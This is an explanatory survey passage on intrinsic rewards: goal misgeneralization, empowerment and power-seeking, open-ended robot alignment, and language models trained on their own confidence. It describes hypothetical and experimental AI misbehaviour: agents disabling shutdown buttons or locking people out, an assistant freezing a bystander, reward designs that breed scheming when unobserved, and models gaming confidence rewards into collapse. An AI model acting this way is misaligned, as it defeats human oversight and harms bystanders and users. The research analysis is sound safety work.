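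The closest experimental evidence comes from agents that learn by watching others. Ndousse and colleagues placed agents in a grid alongside experts. The agents had to visit tiles in a hidden order and were penalized for mistakes. Without an auxiliary loss, every agent stopped after its first tile. When the auxiliary task was to predict the next observation, most agents learned to watch an expert find the order and then follow it, and they outperformed the experts. Agents that always trained with experts eventually stopped exploring when they were alone.

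*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) used a 3D version of this task, with coloured spheres instead of tiles. An auxiliary loss trained the network to predict the position of an expert partner. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route, but when trained without this loss, it ignored the partner and scored zero.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) then paired this agent with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the partner, although it had never earned a reward for following as such and its observations included the penalties it was receiving. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

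The experiments don't establish that the auxiliary loss caused the failure. The agent without the loss scored zero, so they don't compare two equally rewarded policies. The partners in training also always knew the right order, which made following them a good strategy. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggested training with a wider range of partners, according to Shah and colleagues.

More accurate predictions may not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if an agent plans with a biased idea of what is rewarding, a better model of the world could help it pursue the wrong goal more competently. The predictions can also depend on how the agent behaved during training. If the corridor robot always moves right, its network can predict the next image without learning what moving left does. *AnyGoal* (2026) found that world models often fail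 when an agent pursues a new goal, even if each state and action is familiar on its own.

There seems to be no published experiment that changes only the auxiliary loss and measures which of two equally rewarded goals an agent learns. One could work as follows:

1. Build many corridors in which the door is always on the right, so that "go to the door" and "go right" earn the same return.
2. Train four groups of agents with the same reward and network. One group has no auxiliary loss, one predicts the door's position, one predicts the robot's own position, and one predicts door positions taken from other corridors.
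3. Keep training until all groups earn the same return, and repeat with many random starting weights, since each trained agent provides only one example of a learned goal.
4. Freeze the networks and test them in new corridors with the door on the left. Count how many agents go to the door and how many go to the right-hand end.

The researchers would also have to rule out that the agents were simply incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by testing agents in new environments where the two goals still agree, and measuring how well they achieve the unintended goal where the goals differ. If agents became more likely to go to the door when trained to predict its position, but not when trained to predict mismatched positions, the content of the auxiliary loss would have changed the learned goal. Repeating the test with different weights on the loss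 would show how strong the effect is.

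## Giving an agent drives instead of a task

Novelty bonuses and auxiliary losses usually help an agent learn a task that the designer has already chosen. But sometimes the designer doesn't know the tasks yet. A household robot, for example, might have to learn about a home before its owner asks for anything. The designer can then leave out the task reward and train the agent on a general drive, such as curiosity. Other drives reward the agent for influencing its surroundings, learning distinct skills, or reaching goals it sets itself.

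### Measuring influence in bits

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of influence called empowerment. It is the channel capacity between an agent's actions and a later state, meaning the most information the actions could carry about that state:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S') = \max_{p(a)} \big[H(S') - H(S' \mid A)\big]$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting in state $s$, and $S'$ is the state $n$ steps later. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $S'$. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions.

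An agent has 2 bits of empowerment if it can choose among four actions that each lead to a different state. If it picks them equally often, the outcome is uncertain by 2 bits, and knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty. Empowerment is 0 in a dead end, where every action leads to the same state. It is also 0 if every action opens one of four doors at random, because knowing the action then doesn't help predict the outcome. Random pictures on a screen therefore add nothing to an agent's empowerment, although they can keep a curious agent watching forever.

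In two steps, the corridor robot can reach five cells from cell 5, which gives an empowerment of $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. From cell 0 it can reach three cells, which gives 1.58 bits. Entering the door ends the episode, after which the robot has no influence. A robot that maximises its empowerment would stay between cells 2 and 8 and never deliver anything.

The exact calculation soon takes a lot of computation, since even this robot has 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves. Many researchers instead use effective empowerment, the mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows.

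### Learning skills that look different

Skill discovery applies the same idea to a whole set of behaviours. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill number $z$ at random, and its policy takes this number as an extra input. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell from the agent's state which skill it is using. The agent earns more when the discriminator succeeds:

$$r = \log_2 q(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z)$$

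Here $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct skill, and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill. With four equally likely skills, the reward is 2 bits when $q(z \mid s)$ is 1, 1 bit when it is 1/2, and 0 when it is 1/4, which is the same as guessing at random. The average reward can't exceed the mutual information between skills and states, so the agent can raise it only by making its skills easier to tell apart.

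The formula doesn't specify which differences matter. The corridor robot could earn the full 2 bits by learning to stop in cells 0, 3, 6 and 9. A robot arm could earn them by holding four poses without touching anything. This may help explain why the family of objectives that reward distinguishable outcomes prepared agents for later tasks less well than curiosity did in Keller and colleagues' comparison of 24 objectives.

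### Agents that set their own goals

An agent can also practise reaching particular states. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) describes LEXA, a system that does this with two policies. The explorer earns reward for reaching situations where an ensemble of predictors gives differing predictions. The achiever learns to reproduce the scene in an image taken from the robot's memory. The robot can therefore only set itself goals it has already encountered, so the explorer's reward also determines what the achiever practises.

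Researchers call this kind of training open-ended learning. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, define its aim as the best average performance over all the goals $g$ that a user might later choose:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R(g)]\big]$$

In a real home, this spreads a robot's time over far too many goals. A robot that divides 1,000 hours equally among 1,000 goals spends one hour on each, even if its owner cares about only ten. Baldassarre and colleagues also warn that a robot exploring freely might search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room.

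### Is a drive to keep options open a drive for power?

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to avoid being switched off, because shutdown would reduce its empowerment to 0 bits. It also has a reason to restrain people. Suppose a robot can open any one of four doors, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment, but half the time a person overrides it and picks a door at random. The robot then gets the door it chose with probability 0.625, and its empowerment falls to about 0.45 bits. It could gain 1.55 bits by locking the person out, since the formula treats the person's choices as noise. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent.

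Agents with ordinary tasks may seek options too. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Alexander Turner and others suggesting that most reward functions favour keeping more choices open. But those agents value options as a means to completing their tasks. The delivery robot gives up its options when it goes through the door, which a robot that values only empowerment never has a reason to do.

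Empowerment is narrower than political power, however. An agent that looks two steps ahead gains nothing from money or allies that would help only later. The measure also ignores how much each state matters. A panel of ten switches that control nothing offers up to 10 bits, as much as a choice among 1,024 policies for a country, so an agent might settle for the panel. The worry is justified for agents with long horizons that share their surroundings with people, but it rests mainly on the formula. Most experiments with empowerment have used grid worlds and simple games, where an agent has little power to seek.

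### Purposes, desires and goals

Baldassarre and colleagues propose to steer open-ended robots with a hierarchy of three levels:

- A purpose is what a designer or user wants, such as fruit sorted into different containers.
- A desire is the robot's own representation of a purpose, independent of any particular place. The designer builds in some desires, called needs, such as keeping the battery charged. The robot learns others, called missions, from its users.
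- A goal is a desired state in one setting, such as bananas in this basket and pineapples in that case.

The purpose–desire alignment problem is to give the robot desires that match what people want. A robot meant to put fruit in containers might instead learn the mission "round things in containers", which would work in a kitchen full of apples but would also lead it to put away tennis balls. The purpose–goal grounding problem is to turn a desire into suitable goals in a new place, where a robot with the right mission might still mistake the waste bin for a fruit container. If both problems are solved, the user's purpose and the robot's desire correspond to the same states of the world in every setting, which Baldassarre and colleagues call triangular alignment.

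In their formal version, a purpose is a set of points with nonzero utility in a space of features, such as the number of apples in a basket. An alignment function links each point of a mission to a point of the purpose, and the mission point takes on the utility of the purpose point. This defines a correct mission but doesn't explain how the robot could learn the alignment function. In one of their scenarios, the user teaches the robot by saying "Robot: well done!" Praise is then a proxy for the purpose, and the robot could learn to get praise in ways that don't serve the purpose.

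A robot with several desires also has to choose between them. It can rank them strictly, so that not hurting people always comes before cleaning, or use a utility function to weigh them against each other. In the scenario, charging has a utility of 0.7 when the battery is at 30%, and more as the battery runs down. It may be acceptable for a low battery to outweigh a cleaning mission, but it should not outweigh a safety need.

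### A robot that practises with the right objects

Cartoni and colleagues tested part of this framework with a simulated robot arm, three coloured cubes and two boxes. The user stated a purpose aloud, either "learn to manipulate blue objects" or the same for green objects. A vision model listed the objects on the table, and a language model picked those relevant to the purpose. The arm then started each episode near a relevant object. LEXA's explorer received its usual novelty reward plus two rewards of equal weight, one for being within 15 cm of the object and one for lifting it by at least 5 cm.

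The researchers then tested the robot on 24 goals, including holding poses, reaching for a cube, pushing it and placing it in a box. On goals involving the chosen cube, the robot did better than both plain LEXA and a reconstruction of ALAN, a later system that also starts near objects. It learned to put the cube in a box, a task on which the other two made no progress. On goals involving the other cube, it lost some performance.

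Neither pushing nor placing earned a reward of its own during exploration, so focusing on an object helped the robot learn related skills. But each condition had only three training runs, except LEXA, which had nine, and the designers chose the rewards for approaching and lifting by hand. The experiment also avoided the harder part of the alignment problem, since picking the blue cube from a list leaves little room for misunderstanding.

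### The case for acceptable misalignment

Two researchers behind the purpose framework, Richard Duro and Vieri Giuliano Santucci, later joined in a more pessimistic argument. van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, claim that full alignment of open-ended robots is impossible in theory and in practice. They doubt that anyone can build a robot with genuine moral understanding, and note that such a robot might not share human values anyway. The alternative is to give the robot a set of values, which raises four difficulties:

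- Whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone.
- A short list of values leaves much open to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts.
- People's values change over time.
- Designers may fail to encode the values, with all their exceptions, in a machine.

These difficulties don't prove that full alignment is impossible, because Van Lier and colleagues describe each as something that might go wrong. The conclusion also depends on what full alignment means. If a robot must satisfy everyone at once, disagreement between people rules it out, and no person could meet that standard either. The argument is much weaker for a robot that only has to sort fruit without hurting anyone or damaging anything.

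Van Lier and colleagues' practical advice does not depend on the impossibility claim. A robot that almost always behaves well can still be unacceptable if its rare failures kill people, while frequent small mistakes may be tolerable if people can easily undo them. They therefore ask whether the remaining risk is limited, whether its distribution is justified, and whether people can revise their judgement later. They propose introducing robots in stages, testing them in public settings before using them in private homes, with the option to stop at each stage.

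They compare robots to animals, which people can live with because an animal's body, past learning and surroundings limit what it can do. The comparison is less reassuring for a robot that keeps learning, because it can gain new skills after it has been tested, even though its body still sets lasting limits.

### Training an assistant to empower its user

A designer can also make someone else's influence the objective. An assistant that gives people more options might help them without having to guess what they want. Ellis and colleagues applied this idea to language models that suggest code as a person types. Their method, Empower, rests on the observation that predictable text gives its writer little influence over the rest of the program. Let $\ell_{n+1}$ be the next token a person writes, $\ell_{1:n}$ the text so far and $\ell^+$ the future text. Then

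$$I(\ell_{n+1}; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \;\le\; H(\ell_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

If the next token is easy to predict, the entropy on the right is low, so the person's effective empowerment at that point must be low too. The assistant should write such text and stop when a real choice comes up. Ellis and colleagues train it as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to compute the probability of the next token, the next two tokens and so on.
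3. Keep the longest continuation whose probability is above $2^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a threshold set by the designer.
4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation and then stop.

With $\eta = 0.32$, the probability has to stay above about 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the first three together have a probability of 0.84, and the fourth lowers it to 0.34. The assistant therefore learns to suggest three tokens.

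In simulations, a small assistant trained with Empower helped a larger language model, which played the programmer, on 554 competition problems. The larger model solved more than twice as many problems with this assistant as with the strongest alternative.

Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. One used Empower with $\eta = 4$, and the other was the untrained model with suggestions capped at 20 tokens.

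| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.015$), but its cause is less clear. Empower made fewer and shorter suggestions, and people may just have liked being interrupted less. Going by the figures, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. In the simulations, capping the untrained model at 10 tokens gave similar acceptance rates for two of the three assistants, but the programmer solved fewer problems, so brevity alone doesn't explain the simulated results.

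The inequality also implies only that predictable text carries little influence. Unpredictable text may carry little too, as when a programmer picks a name for a variable. The study never uses empowerment as a reward in training. The assistant learns to copy selected pieces of text, so the study doesn't show what an agent would do if it pursued its user's empowerment.

### Measuring the power of many people

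Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, did design an objective for an agent to pursue. They define a person's power by the goals the person could reach:

$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(g)^{\zeta}$$

Here $V(g)$ is the probability that the person would reach goal $g$ if they wanted to, allowing for mistakes and limited knowledge. A person who can choose among four certain outcomes has 2 bits of power, and one with a single certain outcome has 0. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. Suppose one button leads to A or B by coin toss, and another leads to C or D. The channel capacity of this choice is 1 bit. With $\zeta = 2$, the power metric is $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$, because the person can't reliably get any particular outcome.

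The simplest version of the objective combines several people's power by adding up $-2^{-W}$ over everyone, where $W$ is a person's power in bits. Two people with 1 bit each give a total of −1. If the agent takes away one person's last choice, that person's $W$ falls to 0 and their term alone is −1. The other person's term is always negative, so no gain for them can make up for the loss.

The protection fails with three people. Their total starts at −1.5 and improves to −1.25 if one person drops to 0 bits while the other two rise to 3 bits each. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a successor paper, gives the general rule. With an inequality parameter $\xi$, gains for up to $2^\xi - 1$ others, each starting from 1 bit, cannot outweigh the loss of one person's last bit. Protecting someone against the gains of a million others would take a $\xi$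 of about 20.

The 2025 paper includes one small experiment, in which a locked door separated a simulated person from part of a grid. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The 2026 paper has no experiment. It derives the form of the objective from axioms, one of which is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one increases the total. It then works out what an agent would do in simple cases.

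In one of these cases, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. Asking for confirmation raises it to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay, so the robot asks once. A robot that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because that measure doesn't account for human error.

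A robot driven to empower people can behave in some of the same ways as one driven to seek power. Heitzig and Potham find that if such a robot has a pause button and a destroy button, it usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It may even disable the pause button if people depend heavily on the robot. The robot could also gain more power than it gives people, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand.

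### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that serves one user may take options away from someone else. Yang and colleagues studied this in 5 × 5 grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. One type of assistant maximised the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead. Another inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They used 100 random layouts for each level of ability:

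| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses: empowerment objective | Bystander loses: goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant whose effects on the bystander went up or down by chance would score about 50%, so rates near 50% are hard to interpret. The last row is much stronger evidence, because only the objective differed between the two columns. The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander for three steps when the user was near. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, whereas the empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random.

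Other assistants did harm without freezing anyone. One stayed on the bystander's goal. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

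An agent that maximizes a plain sum can still sacrifice the bystander, because it would choose 5 bits for the user and 0 for the bystander over 3 for the user and 1 for the bystander. Heitzig and Potham's formula favors the second option, scoring it at about −0.63 and the first at about −1.03. Their experiment included only one person, so it didn't test this advantage.

### Byrnes's case for a field of reward function design

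Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI that learns as the brain does, argues that choosing what to reward deserves its own field. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a small change to the reward can reverse what an agent pursues. If AlphaZero's designers had swapped the signs of the rewards for winning and losing, the same algorithm would have become very good at losing. Byrnes sees a similar gap in neuroscience, where researchers study how the brain learns from rewards far more than they study the innate drives that produce those rewards. He wants to understand those drives because they sometimes make people compassionate, which suggests that a reward function can produce compassion.

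His central distinction is between rewards that depend only on what an agent visibly does, which he calls "behaviorist", and rewards that also depend on what it is thinking. He expects the first kind to produce scheming in powerful agents, because a penalty for stealing is in practice a penalty for getting caught. If a theft gives a reward of 1 when nobody notices and −20 when someone does, stealing has a positive expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 1 in 21 (about 4.8%). A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never removes it, so training favours an agent that steals only when it is unlikely to be caught.

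Someone who could secretly harm distant strangers may feel bad just thinking about it, and Byrnes argues that this feeling is a negative reward. He conjectures that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when those people are present, then applies what it learned, without updating it, when they are absent. Curiosity bonuses also depend on an agent's internal state, so rewards of this general kind already exist, but nobody has built one that produces compassion.

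Rewarding an agent's thoughts gives it a new way to cheat, because training can change the thoughts instead of the behaviour. Byrnes discussed a related problem in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021). If a frightening encounter with a spider adjusted every connection in a person's brain to make such experiences rarer, the person might avoid camping in the outback, but might also stop recognising spiders. He concluded that perception needs its own training signal, and that an AI's choice of words might need one too, based on honesty rather than success at other work. Heitzig and Potham face the same risk because their robot computes its reward from its own model of the world. They warn that errors in training this model could lead to wishful thinking about what people can do.

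One reply to Byrnes was that a powerful agent will push any single number to an extreme, however clever its design, so safety also requires limits on the agent and tools for inspecting it. Another was a proposal to search for good reward functions by simulation. Byrnes agrees that experiments could help set the strength of each drive, but he thinks theory has to come first, because a search is useless if every function it covers is dangerous.

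A third proposal was to make agents averse to risk, so that they would prefer a modest, reliable payment to an attempt at seizing power, whatever else they wanted. A fourth was to give agents goals that would lead them to let people shut them down, or that would leave them no reason to fool their monitors. Byrnes replied that such goals concern an agent's motivation more than its reward function, and that the two are related but different. A designer can write the reward function as code, but what the trained agent cares about also depends on the learning algorithm and the agent's experiences.

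## Letting a language model score its own answers

Several groups have already trained language models to solve problems by rewarding only the model's confidence in its answers or the agreement between them. Byrnes's concern that training can change an agent's thoughts instead of its behaviour applies to these experiments.

The usual alternative is to check each answer with a program, which *Tulu 3* (2024) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model earns a fixed reward if the program finds its answer correct, and 0 otherwise. But someone has to supply the correct answers or write the tests, and many tasks have no single right answer. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) add in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that future models may work on problems that people cannot grade. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond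 Human Supervision*, that a reward becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

### Three rewards without an answer key

At each step $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens, a language model gives every token $j$ in its vocabulary $V$ a probability $p_t(j)$. Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far these probabilities are from the uniform distribution $U$, where all tokens are equally likely:

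$$r_{\text{cert}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j \in V} \log\big(|V|\,p_t(j)\big)$$

Entropy minimisation rewards low uncertainty about the next token:

$$r_{\text{ent}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

A variant rewards the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. This is exactly Dai and colleagues' surprise bonus with the sign reversed.

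Majority voting scores answers without using these probabilities. The model answers the same question $N$ times, and training treats the most common final answer $\hat a$ as correct, so answer $a_i$ gets a reward of $r_i = 1$ if $a_i = \hat a$ and 0 otherwise. *TTRL* (2025) trains models this way on the test questions themselves, taking the vote over 64 answers.

None of these rewards depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, and the model gives the same probabilities at every step of an answer:

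| | Confident wrong answer | Hesitant right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Self-certainty | 2.08 | 0.43 |
| Negative entropy | −0.17 | −0.94 |
| Reward from an answer key | 0 | 1 |

If these two answers form a GRPO group, self-certainty gives the wrong one an advantage of +1 and the right one −1, so training makes the wrong answer more likely. Using an answer key would reverse the signs. Voting fails in the same way when five of eight answers share a mistake.

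### Early gains

Confidence might still be a useful reward if models are usually more confident when they are right. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 7,500 mathematics problems. They then tested it on two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH500) and two on computer code (LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O):

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
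|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty came close to known answers in mathematics and did better on code, although the model had trained only on mathematics.

A model can also score higher just by writing answers that the grader can read. Training with self-certainty raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training the model tended to produce repetitive text. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including three on confidence rewards, and found that most reported starting scores well below those in official releases or standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the original model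 when tested properly.

### Later collapse

The gains often disappear with more training. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen base models with self-certainty and two entropy rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, then eventually fell below its starting level. Most of the early improvement came from following instructions better, and models that had already had instruction training gained little. Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, was an exception and kept improving.

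As training continued, the models less frequently used words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a point where a model reconsiders. The next token is usually uncertain at such points, so rewarding certainty discourages these words.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme collapse. Between steps 30 and 80 of an Intuitor run on Qwen3-1.7B, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell from 73.43% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero in a run on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In a separate comparison, Intuitor's accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%.

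In one example, the model has to add up the divisors of 284 that are smaller than 284, then do the same for the total. An early version of the model solved it. The final version calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but left 142 out of its list of divisors. It checked the incomplete list repeatedly and got the wrong answer, yet its self-certainty was 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the early version's correct answer.

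The form of the reward affects how a model fails. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers the product. The entropy reward and its log-probability variant led to repetition, because a model can lower its average uncertainty by repeating predictable text. Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly. Even with settings tuned for each method, nearly every run eventually got worse. Training with majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps under the most stable settings.

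### Sharpening what the model already knows

He and colleagues explain both the gains and the collapse as sharpening, in which training strengthens preferences the model already had. Suppose majority voting rewards an answer that the model gives with probability $p$, and a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ limits how far the policy moves from its current version. The best policy for that round gives the answer with probability

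$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

If $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.4$, three such rounds would raise the probability to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93. Real updates move only part of the way. He et al. proved that if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability, the model ends up always giving that answer, whether it is right or wrong.

To test this, they trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

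Rewarding confidence can also reinforce an answer that was rare at first. In a simplified example by Lu and colleagues, a model starts with three kinds of answer: a hesitant wrong one with probability 0.80, a fairly confident right one with probability 0.19, and a very confident wrong one with probability 0.01. Training on self-certainty first shifts probability away from the hesitant answer, and the chance of a right answer rises to about 0.52. Probability then shifts to the very confident wrong answer, and the chance of a right answer falls towards zero. The training rewards confidence throughout, so early gains in accuracy don't show that further training will help.

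Training can also make a model's confidence less informative about whether its answers are correct. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared models' self-certainty on correct and incorrect programs after training. A model trained on self-certainty became more confident in both, which narrowed the gap between them. A model trained with GRPO kept a stronger link between confidence and correctness.

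A designer can avoid this by using confidence only to choose between finished answers, so that no training inflates it. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, had Qwen3-14B write 32 programs for each task in a coding benchmark. Picking the program with the highest self-certainty raised accuracy from 39.9% to 46.2%. The same rule lowered the model's success on tool-use tasks from 25.9% to 18.0%, so confidence can mislead even when it isn't used for training.

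### When random rewards work too

An improved score doesn't show that the reward contained useful information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some of them deliberately useless, and measured the change in its accuracy on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Most common answer | 27.1 |
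| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Majority voting beat a random reward by only 5.7 points here, though it looked almost as good as an answer key. The random reward often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which keeps random updates from cancelling out. Under this rule, GRPO, like PPO, stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.05 reaches it at 0.06 on the way up and 0.04 on the way down. A token with probability 0.9 would reach its upper limit at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping can only block decreases in its probability. Random updates therefore tend to make likely tokens likelier. Qwen2.5-Math often wrote its reasoning as computer code,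 without running it, and its answers tended to be better when it did. Spurious rewards raised the share of answers with such code from 65% to over 90%.

Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test problems before. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark without previously seen problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

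Neither explanation accounts for every result. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that spurious rewards can help even without such contamination, and that lowering entropy alone is not enough to improve a model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two reasoning tasks, although the model almost never reasoned in code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random rewards to measure what a model can already do, because they can strengthen existing abilities without providing any information about correctness.

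Anyone testing a confidence reward should therefore also train the same model with random rewards, and repeat the comparison on several model families, as *Spurious Rewards* recommends. Only the gain beyond the random reward is evidence that the confidence reward gave the model useful information. Che and colleagues applied the same reasoning when they used mismatched observations to test whether prediction helps agents.

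### A more selective reward

Lu and colleagues tried to make self-certainty harder to exploit. An answer can have a high average because of a few very confident stretches, so their method, SIF, compares answers across the whole range of confidence:

1. Generate eight answers to a question and leave out any shorter than 550 tokens.
2. Sort the tokens in each answer from most to least certain, and average self-certainty over ten windows of 100 tokens spread across this ranking.
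3. Count one answer as beating another if it is more certain in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. Give a reward of 1 to answers that beat at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.
5. Skip the question if all the remaining answers earn the same reward.

They trained three models on mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. For Intuitor and majority voting, they used the version that did best during training, while the SIF figures are for the final version:

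| Model | No training | Intuitor | Majority vote | SIF | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

Simpler changes did not prevent collapse. Rewarding the two most confident answers in each group raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on held-out problems to 75.9%, but accuracy ended at 6.1%. Randomly discarding 40% of the answers left accuracy at 15.1%.

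SIF's largest gain was on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which belongs to the model family that benefited so much from random rewards, and the comparison had no random-reward control. The runs lasted only 115 steps, and SIF's accuracy on its training problems fell from 75.2% to 71.1% between the middle and the end. SIF slowed the decline, but a confident wrong answer can still win every comparison, so longer training might undo the gains.

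### Warning signs and when to stop

The clearest warning sign is a rising reward combined with falling accuracy on problems with known answers. Several other signs need no answer key:

- Answers suddenly become much shorter, or the size of the gradient jumps. Zhang and colleagues saw both when training collapsed.
- Text becomes repetitive. In Lu and colleagues' Intuitor run, the most frequent word's average share of an answer rose from 9.1% to 11.5%.
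- Words that signal reconsideration become rarer.
- Entropy falls quickly. This sign is ambiguous, because entropy also falls during successful training.

These signs are better used as reasons to check than as automatic rules. Lu and colleagues tried excluding answers whose self-certainty, variance, length or entropy crossed a threshold. Final accuracy ranged from 61.4% to 65.6%, compared with 62.7% for ordinary Intuitor and 72.7% for SIF.

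The safest stopping rule is to keep a small set of problems with known answers out of training, test the model on them regularly, and return to the best saved version when accuracy declines. Lu and colleagues tested every ten steps. The best version of Qwen3-1.7B trained with Intuitor scored 4.3 points higher than the original model across the 12 benchmarks, so stopping in time can preserve a gain. Stopping after a fixed number of steps is unreliable because some runs declined after 20 steps and others lasted for hundreds.

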